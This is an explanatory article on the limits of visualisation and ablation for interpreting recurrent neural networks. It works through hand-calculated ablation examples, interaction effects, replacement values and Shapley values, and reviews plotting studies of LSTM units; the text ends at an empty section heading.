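# Limits of visualisation and ablation for explaining recurrent neural networks

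## Recurrent networks, and what it means to visualise or ablate them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or a list of numbers, one item at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Whatever the network retains of earlier items has to pass through the hidden state, so attempts to explain a recurrent network usually focus on it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on examples. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in the hidden state during training, and people may not be able to find any afterwards.

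Researchers have relied mostly on visualisation and ablation. Visualisation means plotting the network's internal activity for a person to inspect. Ablation means replacing part of that activity with a fixed value and measuring the change in the network's behaviour; some authors call it a knockout or a lesion. Both work best when a piece of information sits in one identifiable place. If many parts hold it jointly, a plot of any one part may look like noise, and ablating any one part may change the network's behaviour very little.

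### The recurrent update

The plainest recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the current input:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, W and U are matrices of weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another matrix, the readout V, converts the hidden state into an output, y(t) = V h(t). In a language model, this output contains a score for every word or character that could come next.

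A network with two numbers in its hidden state is small enough to run by hand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published as test cases for interpretability, includes the weights of one that the researchers built themselves. This network receives two numbers in turn and must output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. The hidden state starts at (0, 0) and f is ReLU. U is the column (+1, −1), W has the rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and V has the rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1).

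Suppose the inputs are 5 and then 3. At the first step W contributes nothing, because the hidden state is still zero, and U turns the 5 into (5, −5). ReLU replaces the negative entry with zero, so h(1) = (5, 0). At the second step W turns (5, 0) into (−5, 5), U turns the 3 into (3, −3), and the sum is (−2, 2), so h(2) = (0, 2). The readout is then (−2, 2), with the higher score in the second position, where the 3 was. The same steps with other inputs show that the first unit always ends up with the positive part of the second number minus the first, and the second unit with the positive part of the first number minus the second.

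### LSTMs and GRUs

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the standard remedy, and it is the architecture behind much of the evidence on visualisation and ablation. It adds a second vector, the memory cell c, and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step from h(t) and x(t):

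c(t+1) = forget ⊙ c(t) + input ⊙ g

h(t+1) = output ⊙ tanh(c(t+1))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, g is a vector of candidate new contents with entries between −1 and 1, and tanh squeezes any number into that range. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell value is kept, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, a cell keeps its value for as long as the gates stay there. The original design had no forget gate (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015, *LSTM*). Later researchers added it so that the network could reset its own memory.

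The output gate controls how much of the cell state appears in h. A cell can hold a value for many steps while its output gate is closed, and a plot of h alone would miss that value. The cell state and h both carry over to the next step, so both belong to the hidden state in the broad sense, and careful researchers specify which they plot or ablate.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate memory cell. It computes a candidate hidden state, using one gate to control how much of the old state enters the candidate. A second gate controls how far each number in the hidden state moves from its old value towards its candidate value.

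Recurrent layers are now used mainly in hybrid language models, which combine them with attention layers that directly look up stored entries for earlier words. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 2026, and five of them are hybrids. Many of the newer recurrent layers are called linear attention, which *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) formally treats as a kind of recurrent network.

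### Units, directions and codes

A unit, which many authors call a neuron or cell, is one coordinate of the hidden state. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and it may carry information that no single unit carries. In the two-number network, for example, the first unit after the first step holds the first input if that input was positive and zero otherwise. The second unit holds the input with its sign reversed if the input was negative and zero otherwise. The first unit minus the second equals the input in every case, which is not true of either unit alone.

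Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when a network uses one computing element for each entity it represents. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, classify a code as local, sparse or distributed by the fraction of units that carry the information. Here, a local code is information that one unit or very few units hold, and a distributed code is information that many units hold jointly.

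Information spread over many units is not necessarily spread over many dimensions. Suppose that each of a hundred units holds a fixed multiple of a single number s. The code is distributed across the units, but as s varies, the hidden state moves along one straight line, so a single direction recovers s exactly. If the readout draws equally on all hundred units, ablating one of them changes its total by one per cent, whereas ablating the direction removes s altogether. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that every unit mattered slightly and none mattered much, and would miss the simpler description in terms of a direction. Conversely, a code can involve few units and still fill every dimension available to them, as when two units hold the sum and the difference of two unrelated numbers.

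Units may often be the wrong parts to study. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cite many findings of single neurons that respond to several kinds of input, in both brains and artificial networks. They conclude that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architecture. This is a generalisation, and particular functions may still be located in a single unit.

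### Visualisation as a procedure

To visualise a recurrent network, a researcher runs it on some input, records the value of each unit at each step, and plots those values against the sequence. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this for networks that predict text one character at a time. They coloured each character of the text by the value of one memory cell at that point, from red at −1 to blue at +1, and found a few cells that track something recognisable, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks. They also made plots without the text, in which each gate is a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it spends nearly open (above 0.9) and nearly shut (below 0.1).

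The usual way to show many units at once is a heat map, with time on one axis, units on the other and colour for the value. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found that heat maps become unreadable as the number of units grows, that colour is a weak way to show the most important quantity, and that the layout draws attention to neighbouring rows although the order of the units is arbitrary. Their tool instead draws each unit as a line, with its value on the vertical axis and the words along the horizontal. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool selects the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, then searches a large body of text for other passages where those units behave in the same way. Strobelt and colleagues found LSTM cell values easier to work with than the hidden state h.

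Both of these approaches start from individual stretches of text. Lakretz and colleagues instead averaged the gate and cell values of a chosen unit over hundreds of sentences with the same grammatical structure, and plotted the average and standard deviation at each word position. Averaging guards against generalising from a pattern that appears in only one well-chosen sentence, but it requires the researcher to know beforehand which grammatical contrast is worth plotting.

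### Ablation as a procedure

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a piece of neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers, which are not recurrent, in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. Here, ablation means altering a network after training to find out how that particular network works. Machine learning researchers also use the word for removing components from a design before training. Greff and colleagues removed gates and other components from the LSTM design, trained each reduced design from scratch, and compared the results over 5,400 runs. Such experiments show which components a designer needs.

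Anyone who performs an ablation has to choose the part, the replacement value, the time steps and the behaviour to score.

The ablated part may be a unit, a group of units or a direction. Ablating a direction means subtracting the hidden state's component along it. In the two-number network, ablating the difference between the units after the first step always erases the first input, whereas ablating the first unit erases it only when that input is positive.

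Ablation usually replaces a part's value with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). If a unit normally stays near 0.9, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network a value that may never have occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from how unusual that value is. Mean ablation keeps the unit's usual level and removes only its variation, but the average may also be a value the unit never takes, as when a unit switches between −1 and +1.

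In an ablation, the choice of which behaviour to score matters as much as the choice of which part to remove. Meyes and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and removed its units one at a time. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, mostly through errors on the digit 1. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Neither digit-specific effect would have been visible from overall accuracy alone. Lakretz and colleagues used a much narrower measure for their language model. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and counted how often the network still gave a higher probability to the correct form of a verb than to the wrong one.

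The choice of time steps is peculiar to networks that run through time. In an image classifier of the kind Meyes and colleagues studied, each unit computes once per image. In a recurrent network the same W, U and V act at every step, so a unit that a researcher removes throughout is missing from the current output and also from every later hidden state, because W would have passed its value on. The two-number network shows how much can depend on this. With inputs 5 and 3 the correct answer is the second position, and zero ablation of the first unit has these effects:

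| When the first unit is set to zero | h(1) | h(2) | Readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | second position, correct |
| After the first step only | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | first position, wrong |
| After the second step only | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | second position, correct |
| After both steps | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | tie |

The unit is essential at some time steps and idle at others. Experimenters usually remove a unit for the whole sequence. If they did that here, the network would fail, but they could not tell from the failure whether the unit had been storing the first number or reporting the result. Ablating the unit at each step separately distinguishes these roles but requires many more experiments. Interactions between parts also complicate single removals and need a separate calculation.

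### Probes, and what an explanation is for

A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, trained to read a given quantity from the hidden state. Many papers on language call it a diagnostic classifier. The researcher records hidden states, labels each with the quantity of interest (such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural), fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, so a probe can find information that is not visible in any single unit. Finding the information does not establish that the network uses it. Lakretz and colleagues therefore regard diagnostic classifiers as only indirect evidence about a network's mechanics, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

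Someone who wants a network explained might be asking where it holds a piece of information, which parts its behaviour depends on, or what algorithm it carries out. Plots and probes can help with the first question, and ablation with the second, but answering one does not settle the others. Suppose the two-number network had a third unit that copied the first input and had no outgoing connections. A probe would read the input from it perfectly, but ablating it would change nothing. If the extra unit instead always equalled 1 and the readout used it as a constant, ablating it could ruin the output even though it carried no information about the input.

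The two-number network's algorithm is to subtract and then check the sign of the result. Someone who knew only that the first input can be read from the hidden state, and that both units are necessary, would not yet know this. Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding how a network reaches its decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. A list of important units may help with that, but it does not specify what the units compute together.

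## Calculation: why the effects of single removals need not add up

Most ablation studies remove units one at a time and rank them by the damage. Such a ranking can mislead readers, depending on how the units combine. A unit may have a function even if removing it does no harm, and removing several units together may do noticeably more or less damage than the sum of the separate removals. Examples small enough to work by hand show when this happens.

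Let d(i) be the drop in some score when a researcher removes part i, and d(i, j) the drop when the researcher removes parts i and j together. The interaction between the two parts is

I(i, j) = d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j)

If the interaction is zero, the damage from the joint removal equals the sum of the two separate effects. If it is positive, the damage is greater than that sum, and if it is negative, smaller. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply this formula to transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) also uses it and calls it pairwise epistasis.

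### Redundancy, joint necessity and cancellation

In the following table the score is the margin, in arbitrary points, by which the right answer beats the wrong one.

| How A and B combine | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Redundancy: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Joint necessity: both are needed | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
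| Cancellation: B works against A | 100 | −20 | 80 | 0 |

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates redundancy with a stock example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so anyone who tests the rocks one at a time will conclude that neither broke it. The same happens in a network when two units feed a third that has reached its ceiling. If the third unit computes min(1, a + b), and a and b are both 1, its value is 1 with both inputs, 1 with either alone, and 0 with neither.

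Redundancy can also involve a part that stays at zero until another part fails. Suppose that a primary unit holds a positive signal, P = s, that a backup unit computes B = ReLU(s − P), and that the output is P + B. In the intact network B is zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting P to zero makes B rise to s, which leaves the output unchanged. Setting both to zero makes the output zero. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from a part that does nothing under any score based only on the part's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact network. They therefore remove a known part first, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other part. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also warns that a part may matter even if ablating it has no effect, because the network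 may hold the same information elsewhere.

Real backups usually compensate less fully than this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study of language models in which the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The remaining 30 per cent was large enough to detect with a single removal.

When two parts are jointly necessary, single removals find both, but each removal loses all 100 points, so the separate effects add up to 200 when only 100 can be lost. Heimersheim and Nanda compare removal with the opposite experiment, in which the researcher starts from a run that has gone wrong and restores one part to its correct value. Suppose that C is active only if A and B both are (an AND arrangement). Removing either A or B switches C off, but restoring only one of them does not switch it on. If C needs only one of the two (an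 OR arrangement), removing one has no effect, but restoring one switches C on. Removal therefore suits AND arrangements, and restoration suits OR arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the parts' effects sum, and also reports that methods based on removal cannot fully recover the OR case.

Cancellation is obvious when removing a part improves the score. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing one low-ranked component of a large language model slightly raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Less obviously, cancellation can also hide how much the cancelled part contributes. Suppose that A adds 3 points to the margin, and that B takes A's value as input and subtracts 0.7 times that value. The margin is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. Removing A also removes B's input, so the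 margin falls by only 0.9, although A was contributing 3. Removing B raises the margin by 2.1. The two single drops sum to 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, but removing both parts lowers the margin by 0.9, so the interaction is 0.9 − (−1.2) = +2.1.

Removing A alone cannot distinguish this from an imperfect backup, because in both cases a part that contributes 3 points is lost and the margin falls by less than 1. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what earlier researchers took for backups switching on was opposition that had been there all along and disappeared with the signal it opposed. In four transformers that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 directions that this signal could reach, 52 reliably worked against it, in rough proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it,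 though the ratio reflects how they selected the directions. A single deletion could not have established this, because it gives only one point on the curve of effect against signal strength, and the two explanations differ in the shape of that curve.

### How many removals a complete account would take

A network with n units allows n single removals, n(n − 1)/2 removals of pairs, and 2^n removals counting every subset. For the 1,300-unit language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, that means 1,300 single tests, 844,350 pair tests and about 10^391 subsets. In a recurrent network, the researcher may also want to treat each unit at each time step as a separate part, which multiplies n by the length of the sequence.

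Testing every pair of units can miss effects that appear only when larger subsets are removed. Suppose three units hold copies of a signal and any one copy is enough. Removing any one or two of them leaves the score intact, and only removing all three changes it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in general, the effect of a joint removal equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more of the removed parts. In the three-unit example, the single effects and pairwise terms are all zero, so the three-way term equals the whole effect.

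### A signal spread over a hundred units

Removing a single unit can also have little effect because many other units carry the same signal. In the earlier case of a hundred units that share one signal, let each unit equal s, where s is +1 or −1. The readout averages the units, and the network's answer is the sign of the average. Zeroing one unit changes the average to 0.99s, and zeroing k units changes it to (1 − k/100)s.

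If the score is the size of the average, the effects add exactly, with each of the hundred units accounting for 1 per cent. If the score is the accuracy of the answer, removing 99 units changes nothing, but removing the last one reduces the network to guessing. The same removals are therefore additive on one scale and highly redundant on the other, so the interaction between units depends on the chosen score as well as the network.

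A researcher who kept only units with an effect above 2 per cent would discard all hundred on either scale, even though ablating the one direction they share would destroy the signal. A hundred separate signals of equal importance would also produce a hundred equal effects, so the researcher cannot identify the shared direction from single removals and has to find it by other means, such as the readout weights or a probe.

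### Every removal in the two-number network

The two-number network that ARC built by hand is small enough to calculate the effect of every removal exactly. The calculation begins with why the intact network is always right. Call the first number p and the second q. Let p⁺ be p if p is positive and zero otherwise, and let p⁻ be −p if p is negative and zero otherwise, so that p = p⁺ − p⁻. After the first step, h(1) = (p⁺, p⁻). The recurrent weights W turn this into (p⁻ − p⁺, p⁺ − p⁻) = (−p, p). The input weights U add (q, −q), giving (q − p, p − q), and ReLU keeps whichever entry is positive. The readout subtracts the second unit from the first for one score and does the reverse for the other, which gives (q − p, p − q) again. The first score is therefore higher exactly when p is the smaller number.

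ARC scores its networks on numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random point (p, q) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of a wedge-shaped region is its share of the full circle. Suppose also that a coin toss settles every tie between the scores. Zero ablation then gives these accuracies:

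| Units set to zero | After the first step only | After the last step only | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 87.5% | 75% | 68.75% |
| Second unit | 87.5% | 75% | 68.75% |
| Both units | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The two single-unit rows are identical because changing the signs of p and q swaps the roles of the units. After the first step, the first unit holds p⁺. Zeroing it makes no difference when p is negative. When p is positive, the network in effect compares q with zero, which gives the wrong answer only if q lies between 0 and p. That region is an eighth of the circle, so accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent. After the last step, the same unit holds the positive part of q − p. Zeroing it produces a tie whenever q is larger than p, so half of all pairs are decided at random and accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

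The unit has a different function at each step. Removing it at one step or the other lowers accuracy by 12.5 and 25 points respectively, but removing it at both lowers accuracy by 31.25 points, less than the sum of 37.5, because the later removal partly offsets the effect of the earlier one. When q lies between 0 and p, removing the unit after the first step alone makes the network wrong every time, whereas removing it after both steps produces a tie, which the coin toss resolves correctly half the time.

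The effects do add within a single step. Zeroing the first unit after the last step lowers performance by 25 points, zeroing the second lowers it by 25, and zeroing both lowers it by 50. The effects add because the two units are never active together. Zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing, so the two removals affect different pairs.

This division no longer holds when the units are removed throughout. Removing either unit alone then lowers accuracy by 31.25 points. The two effects add up to 62.5 points, more than the 50 points by which the intact network exceeds chance, so the interaction is 50 − 62.5 = −12.5. The excess comes from the quarter of all pairs in which the two numbers have the same sign and q is closer to zero. On these pairs, the network has to guess if either unit is removed, and removing both lowers accuracy no further, so adding the single effects counts the same loss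 twice.

Even the rule for ties affects the ranking. If every tie went to the first position, zeroing the first unit after the last step would leave accuracy at 100 per cent, while zeroing the second would lower it to 50 per cent. Although the two units are mirror images, the first would appear useless and the second indispensable.

### The value that replaces the unit

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to expect it to be a neutral one. In the two-number network zero is at least a familiar value, since each unit equals zero on half of all pairs after the last step. Other replacements for the first unit at that step still give quite different results:

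| Replacement for the first unit after the last step | Accuracy | Which pairs go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75% | Half of those where q is larger |
| Its value on another random pair | 75% | A quarter of those where q is larger, and a quarter of those where p is larger |
| Its average, 0.564 | 84.5% | Those where p exceeds q by less than 0.564 |
| The constant 0.01 | 99.7% | Those where p exceeds q by less than 0.01 |

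The difference q − p is Gaussian with standard deviation √2, so its positive part averages 1/√π, or about 0.564. With this constant in place, the first position has the higher score unless p − q exceeds 0.564. The network is then right on the 50 per cent of pairs where q is larger and on the 34.5 per cent where p exceeds q by more than the constant.

The method in the second row of the table is called resample ablation. The fourth row is close to what *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) recommends, which is to use the constant that does the least damage. If accuracy is the score, the best constant here is the smallest possible positive number. It makes the first position the default answer, and the second unit overrides the default whenever p is larger. An experimenter who uses zero will report that the first unit contributes 25 points at this step, and one who uses the best constant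 will report that it contributes almost nothing. Both are correct, because zero ablation measures how the network performs with a particular wrong value, while the best constant measures how much performance the network loses when the unit is held at a sensible value instead of varying.

The replacement value also determines whether the effects add, so the same two units at the same step can appear independent or redundant. Replacing the units with zero after the last step gives an interaction of zero. With the average, each single removal causes a drop of about 15.5 points, but replacing both units makes the scores equal on every pair and causes a drop of 50, so the interaction is about +19. With 0.01, the single drops almost vanish while the joint drop is still 50, so the units appear almost perfectly redundant.

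Ahmad and colleagues place the conventional ablation choices on one axis, which they call the dose. At a dose of 1, a part carries its normal signal; at 0, it carries none; and at −1, it carries the signal for the opposite answer. The doses for zero and mean ablation depend on the data and differ from prompt to prompt, so two experiments that use the same type of ablation may not remove the same amount of signal.

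### One number per unit: the Shapley value

The effect of removing a part depends on what else is missing, so giving each part a single number requires picking a context or averaging over contexts. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, distinguish two extreme contexts. The remove-one effect is the effect of removing a part when everything else is intact, and the keep-one effect is the effect of removing it when everything else is already gone. For a unit of the two-number network, with zero ablation at both steps, the remove-one effect is 100 − 68.75 = 31.25 points and the keep-one effect is 68.75 − 50 = 18.75 points. Removing both units has an effect of 50 points, but their remove-one effects add up to 62.5 and their keep-one effects to 37.5.

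The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all contexts. Imagine starting with every part removed and putting the parts back one at a time, in some order. Each part earns the rise in the score at the moment it returns, and its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write it for a network with a set N of n parts as

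φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where V(S) is the score with only the parts in S intact, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out part i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets that have the same size as S. In the two-number network there are only two orders. A unit that returns first earns 18.75 points and a unit that returns second earns 31.25, so each unit has a Shapley value of 25, and the two values sum to exactly 50.

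Ghorbani and Zou justify dividing the credit this way by showing that it is the only division of the total in which a part that never changes the score receives nothing, interchangeable parts receive equal shares, and a part's share of the sum of two scores is the sum of its shares of each. The number of subsets doubles with every extra part, so for large networks they estimate the values from a sample of orders. The Shapley value still requires choosing a replacement for each removed part. In their experiments on image classifiers, Ghorbani and Zou "zero out" a part by fixing it at its average.

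The average can hide what a person trying to explain the network needs to know. In the two-number network, two mirror-image units share 50 points, so by symmetry each must get 25, whether the interaction between them is −12.5, as with zero ablation throughout, or +19, as with mean ablation at the last step. In the earlier table of cases, two fully redundant parts have Shapley values of 50 each, and so do two jointly necessary parts, although removing one part has no effect when the parts are redundant and destroys performance when both are necessary. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help only if both are present or both are absent. If the score is 100 in those cases and 0 when only one neuron is present, restoring the first neuron changes the score by −100 and restoring the second changes it by +100. Averaged over the two orders, both Shapley values are zero, yet removing either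 neuron from the intact network lowers the score from 100 to 0.

Liu and colleagues show the same accounting problem in a network that computes a + b − ab. Each input reaches the output along two paths, one direct and one through a unit that multiplies the inputs. To remove one path without disturbing the others, they give each path its own copy of the input, which turns the function into a1 + b1 − a2b2. They then remove a path by setting its copy to zero.

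| Path | Remove-one | Keep-one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, directly | a | a | a |
| a, through the product | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b, through the product | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b, directly | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − 2ab | a + b | a + b − ab |

The sum of the remove-one effects includes the product twice, because deleting either factor deletes all of it, while the sum of the keep-one effects omits it, because one factor alone has no product. With a = b = 1, the output is 1, but the remove-one effects sum to 0 and the keep-one effects sum to 2. The Shapley values sum to 1, as they must, but they assign −1/2 to each product path, although the observed effect of removing that path is either −1 or 0 in any context.

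In this example, whether a researcher finds redundancy or cancellation also depends on which parts they remove. With a = b = 1, removing the input a from both of its paths leaves the output at 1, so the inputs are redundant. But when the paths are considered separately, a contributes +1 directly and −1 through the product, and the two cancel.

### When single removals are accurate

Single removals can still be reliable. If the output is a sum of separate contributions from each part, every interaction is zero, and n single removals are enough to predict the outcome of all 2^n combinations. Liu and colleagues note that remove-one effects and Shapley values are the same on linear networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues extend the argument to networks that are only roughly linear. They show that the interaction between a part of a transformer and the routes around it is at most the product of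 the size of the change in the part, the size of the change in the other routes, and the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range in question. The same reasoning applies to two units that feed a common later computation. Halving both changes cuts this bound to a quarter, so the effects of small interventions should add up better than those of large ones, provided that the score is smooth.

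Accuracy jumps when one answer's score overtakes another's. In the two-number network, the scores are a linear function of h(2). If a researcher measures the difference between the scores instead of the accuracy, the effects of changing the two units after the last step therefore add exactly, whatever the replacement values. Changes at different steps can still interact, because a ReLU lies between the steps.

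Mueller, who argues at length against single removals, concedes that when several parts of a network push towards the same result, their effects will often be additive, and each will then be large enough to find. He also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of the two-rocks kind in a large language model. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports that, for groups of attention heads in a transformer, a purely additive model explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the effects of combinations that were not used to fit it. That is good enough for a first ranking, but it leaves a substantial share of the variation unexplained.

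One extra experiment can test whether single effects add up. It removes the whole group at once and compares the drop in score with the sum of the single drops, keeping the replacement value, the time steps and the score the same. In the two-number network, the joint drop is 50 points and the single drops sum to 62.5, so the effects overlap. For a pair of parts, the test is conclusive. For a larger group, a mismatch proves that the parts interact, but they may also interact when the totals match, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

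## Observation: what plots of individual units have shown and missed

Researchers need some reason to suspect a part of a network before they ablate it, and they have often found that reason in a plot. In 2015, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei published a few coloured text samples that most later work on plotting recurrent networks refers back to.

### Units that track quotes, line length and indentation

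Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level language models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which is 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, and on 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, which is full of brackets, comments and indentation. The networks had up to three layers, and the largest single-layer LSTM had 512 memory cells.

A person can set weights by hand so that a memory cell records whether the text is inside quotation marks. As far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that training on real text would find such weights. They thought it might not, because their training procedure sent the error signal back through at most 100 characters and so could not directly train the network to remember anything older.

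Karpathy and colleagues found individual cells that track recognisable features of text and code. One starts high at the beginning of each line and decays with each character until the next line break. Others switch on inside quotations, comments, or the bracketed condition of an "if" statement. Another grows stronger as the indentation deepens. One quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, more than twice the distance the error signal could travel during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

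The networks' predictions are consistent with this. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from statistics about the 20 characters before it. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, which is beyond the 20-gram model's range, and the LSTM predicted them distinctly better. The LSTM also predicted closing braces in the code better. Its advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, increased until the distance reached about 60 characters, and then slowly declined. The network as a whole therefore uses information from far back, but the comparison doesn't show whether that information comes from the cells in the plots.

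The paper gives no figure for the share of cells that could be interpreted. In a blog post of May 2015, Karpathy put it at about 5 per cent and wrote that a large portion of the rest did nothing interpretable. He gave no criterion for the count. He also called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is huge and largely distributed. One of his interpretations went beyond what the plot showed. A unit in a network trained on Wikipedia switches on inside double square brackets, but only after the second bracket. Karpathy inferred that some other unit probably counts the brackets, although he had not looked for it.

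When one person looks through hundreds of units, some may also match a pattern by chance. Suppose a passage contains two quotations, which divide it into five stretches, alternately outside and inside quotes. If an unrelated unit were high or low at random in each stretch, it would match the pattern or its exact reverse one time in sixteen, so about 32 of 512 such units would look like quote detectors. A match across a longer passage with ten quotations is much stronger evidence, because the expected number of false detectors falls to about 0.0005.

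### Gate-saturation plots

Karpathy and colleagues plotted each gate by how much of the time it was nearly open (above 0.9) on the horizontal axis and how much of the time it was nearly shut on the vertical axis. A forget gate in the bottom right corner is almost always open, so its cell keeps nearly all of its old value at every step. Several forget gates lay there, and Karpathy and colleagues describe their cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate lay in the top left corner, so no cell discarded its past at every step. No output gate was always open or always shut. In the first layer, most gates lay near the origin, so they spent most of their time at intermediate values, and the researchers could not explain why.

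These plots cover every gate, so they don't depend on hand-picked examples. They don't show what a cell stores, however, and the 0.9 threshold is too low to identify long memory. A forget gate held at 0.9 halves the stored value within seven steps. To keep half of a value over 230 characters without renewing it, the gate would have to average about 0.997. Two cells at the same point in the plot could therefore have memories of very different lengths.

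### Matching a pattern across a whole corpus

Strobelt and colleagues' tool LSTMVis addresses the problem of hand-picked examples by searching for others that match. In one case, the network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of newspaper text. The user chooses "a very marked improvement" as the phrase to match. The selected units must have activations above a threshold throughout the phrase, and the user can also require them to be below that threshold just before or just after it.

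The tool then ranks other passages by how many of the chosen units are on throughout. If two passages tie, the one with fewer additional units on ranks higher. The tool lists the fifty best matches one above another, and the user can colour the words by an annotation that the network never received, such as part of speech. Here the matches were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. A search from "has invited" returned verb phrases.

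Strobelt and colleagues state that the tool can only provide clues about a hypothesis of this kind, not confirm or deny it. They therefore ran a separate check outside the tool. For every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, they recorded which units were on. They then reduced these records to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The noun phrases separated from the verb phrases. This evidence comes from a set of units, and no single unit in the set needs to represent "noun phrase" on its own.

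Single units were rarely interpretable in the networks trained on text and biological data, except for some that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. These exceptions are close to Karpathy's list, and all involve features that explicit marks switch on and off. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, some single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. How local a code looks therefore depends partly on how regular the data are.

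Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that their plots become hard to read as a whole above 500 units. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) argue in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* that drawing a line for each unit does not scale to hundreds or thousands of units, and that crowding is not the only problem. In their experiments, a single unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words, and each word changed the value of almost every unit, so even a legible plot of one unit would show only part of a word's effect.

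RNNVis computes the average change in each unit's value when a given word arrives. It then groups units and words that go together and draws the groups instead of the individual units. Averaging can hide a unit's response to a word. For example, if a text uses the same mark to open and close quotations, the mark raises a quote cell's value half the time and lowers it half the time. The average change is then close to zero, and the cell would appear not to respond to the mark that controls it. RNNVis can also plot the full distribution of responses to a chosen word, which would reveal the two opposite effects, but the user has to think to plot it for that mark.

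### A fifteen-unit network that does arithmetic

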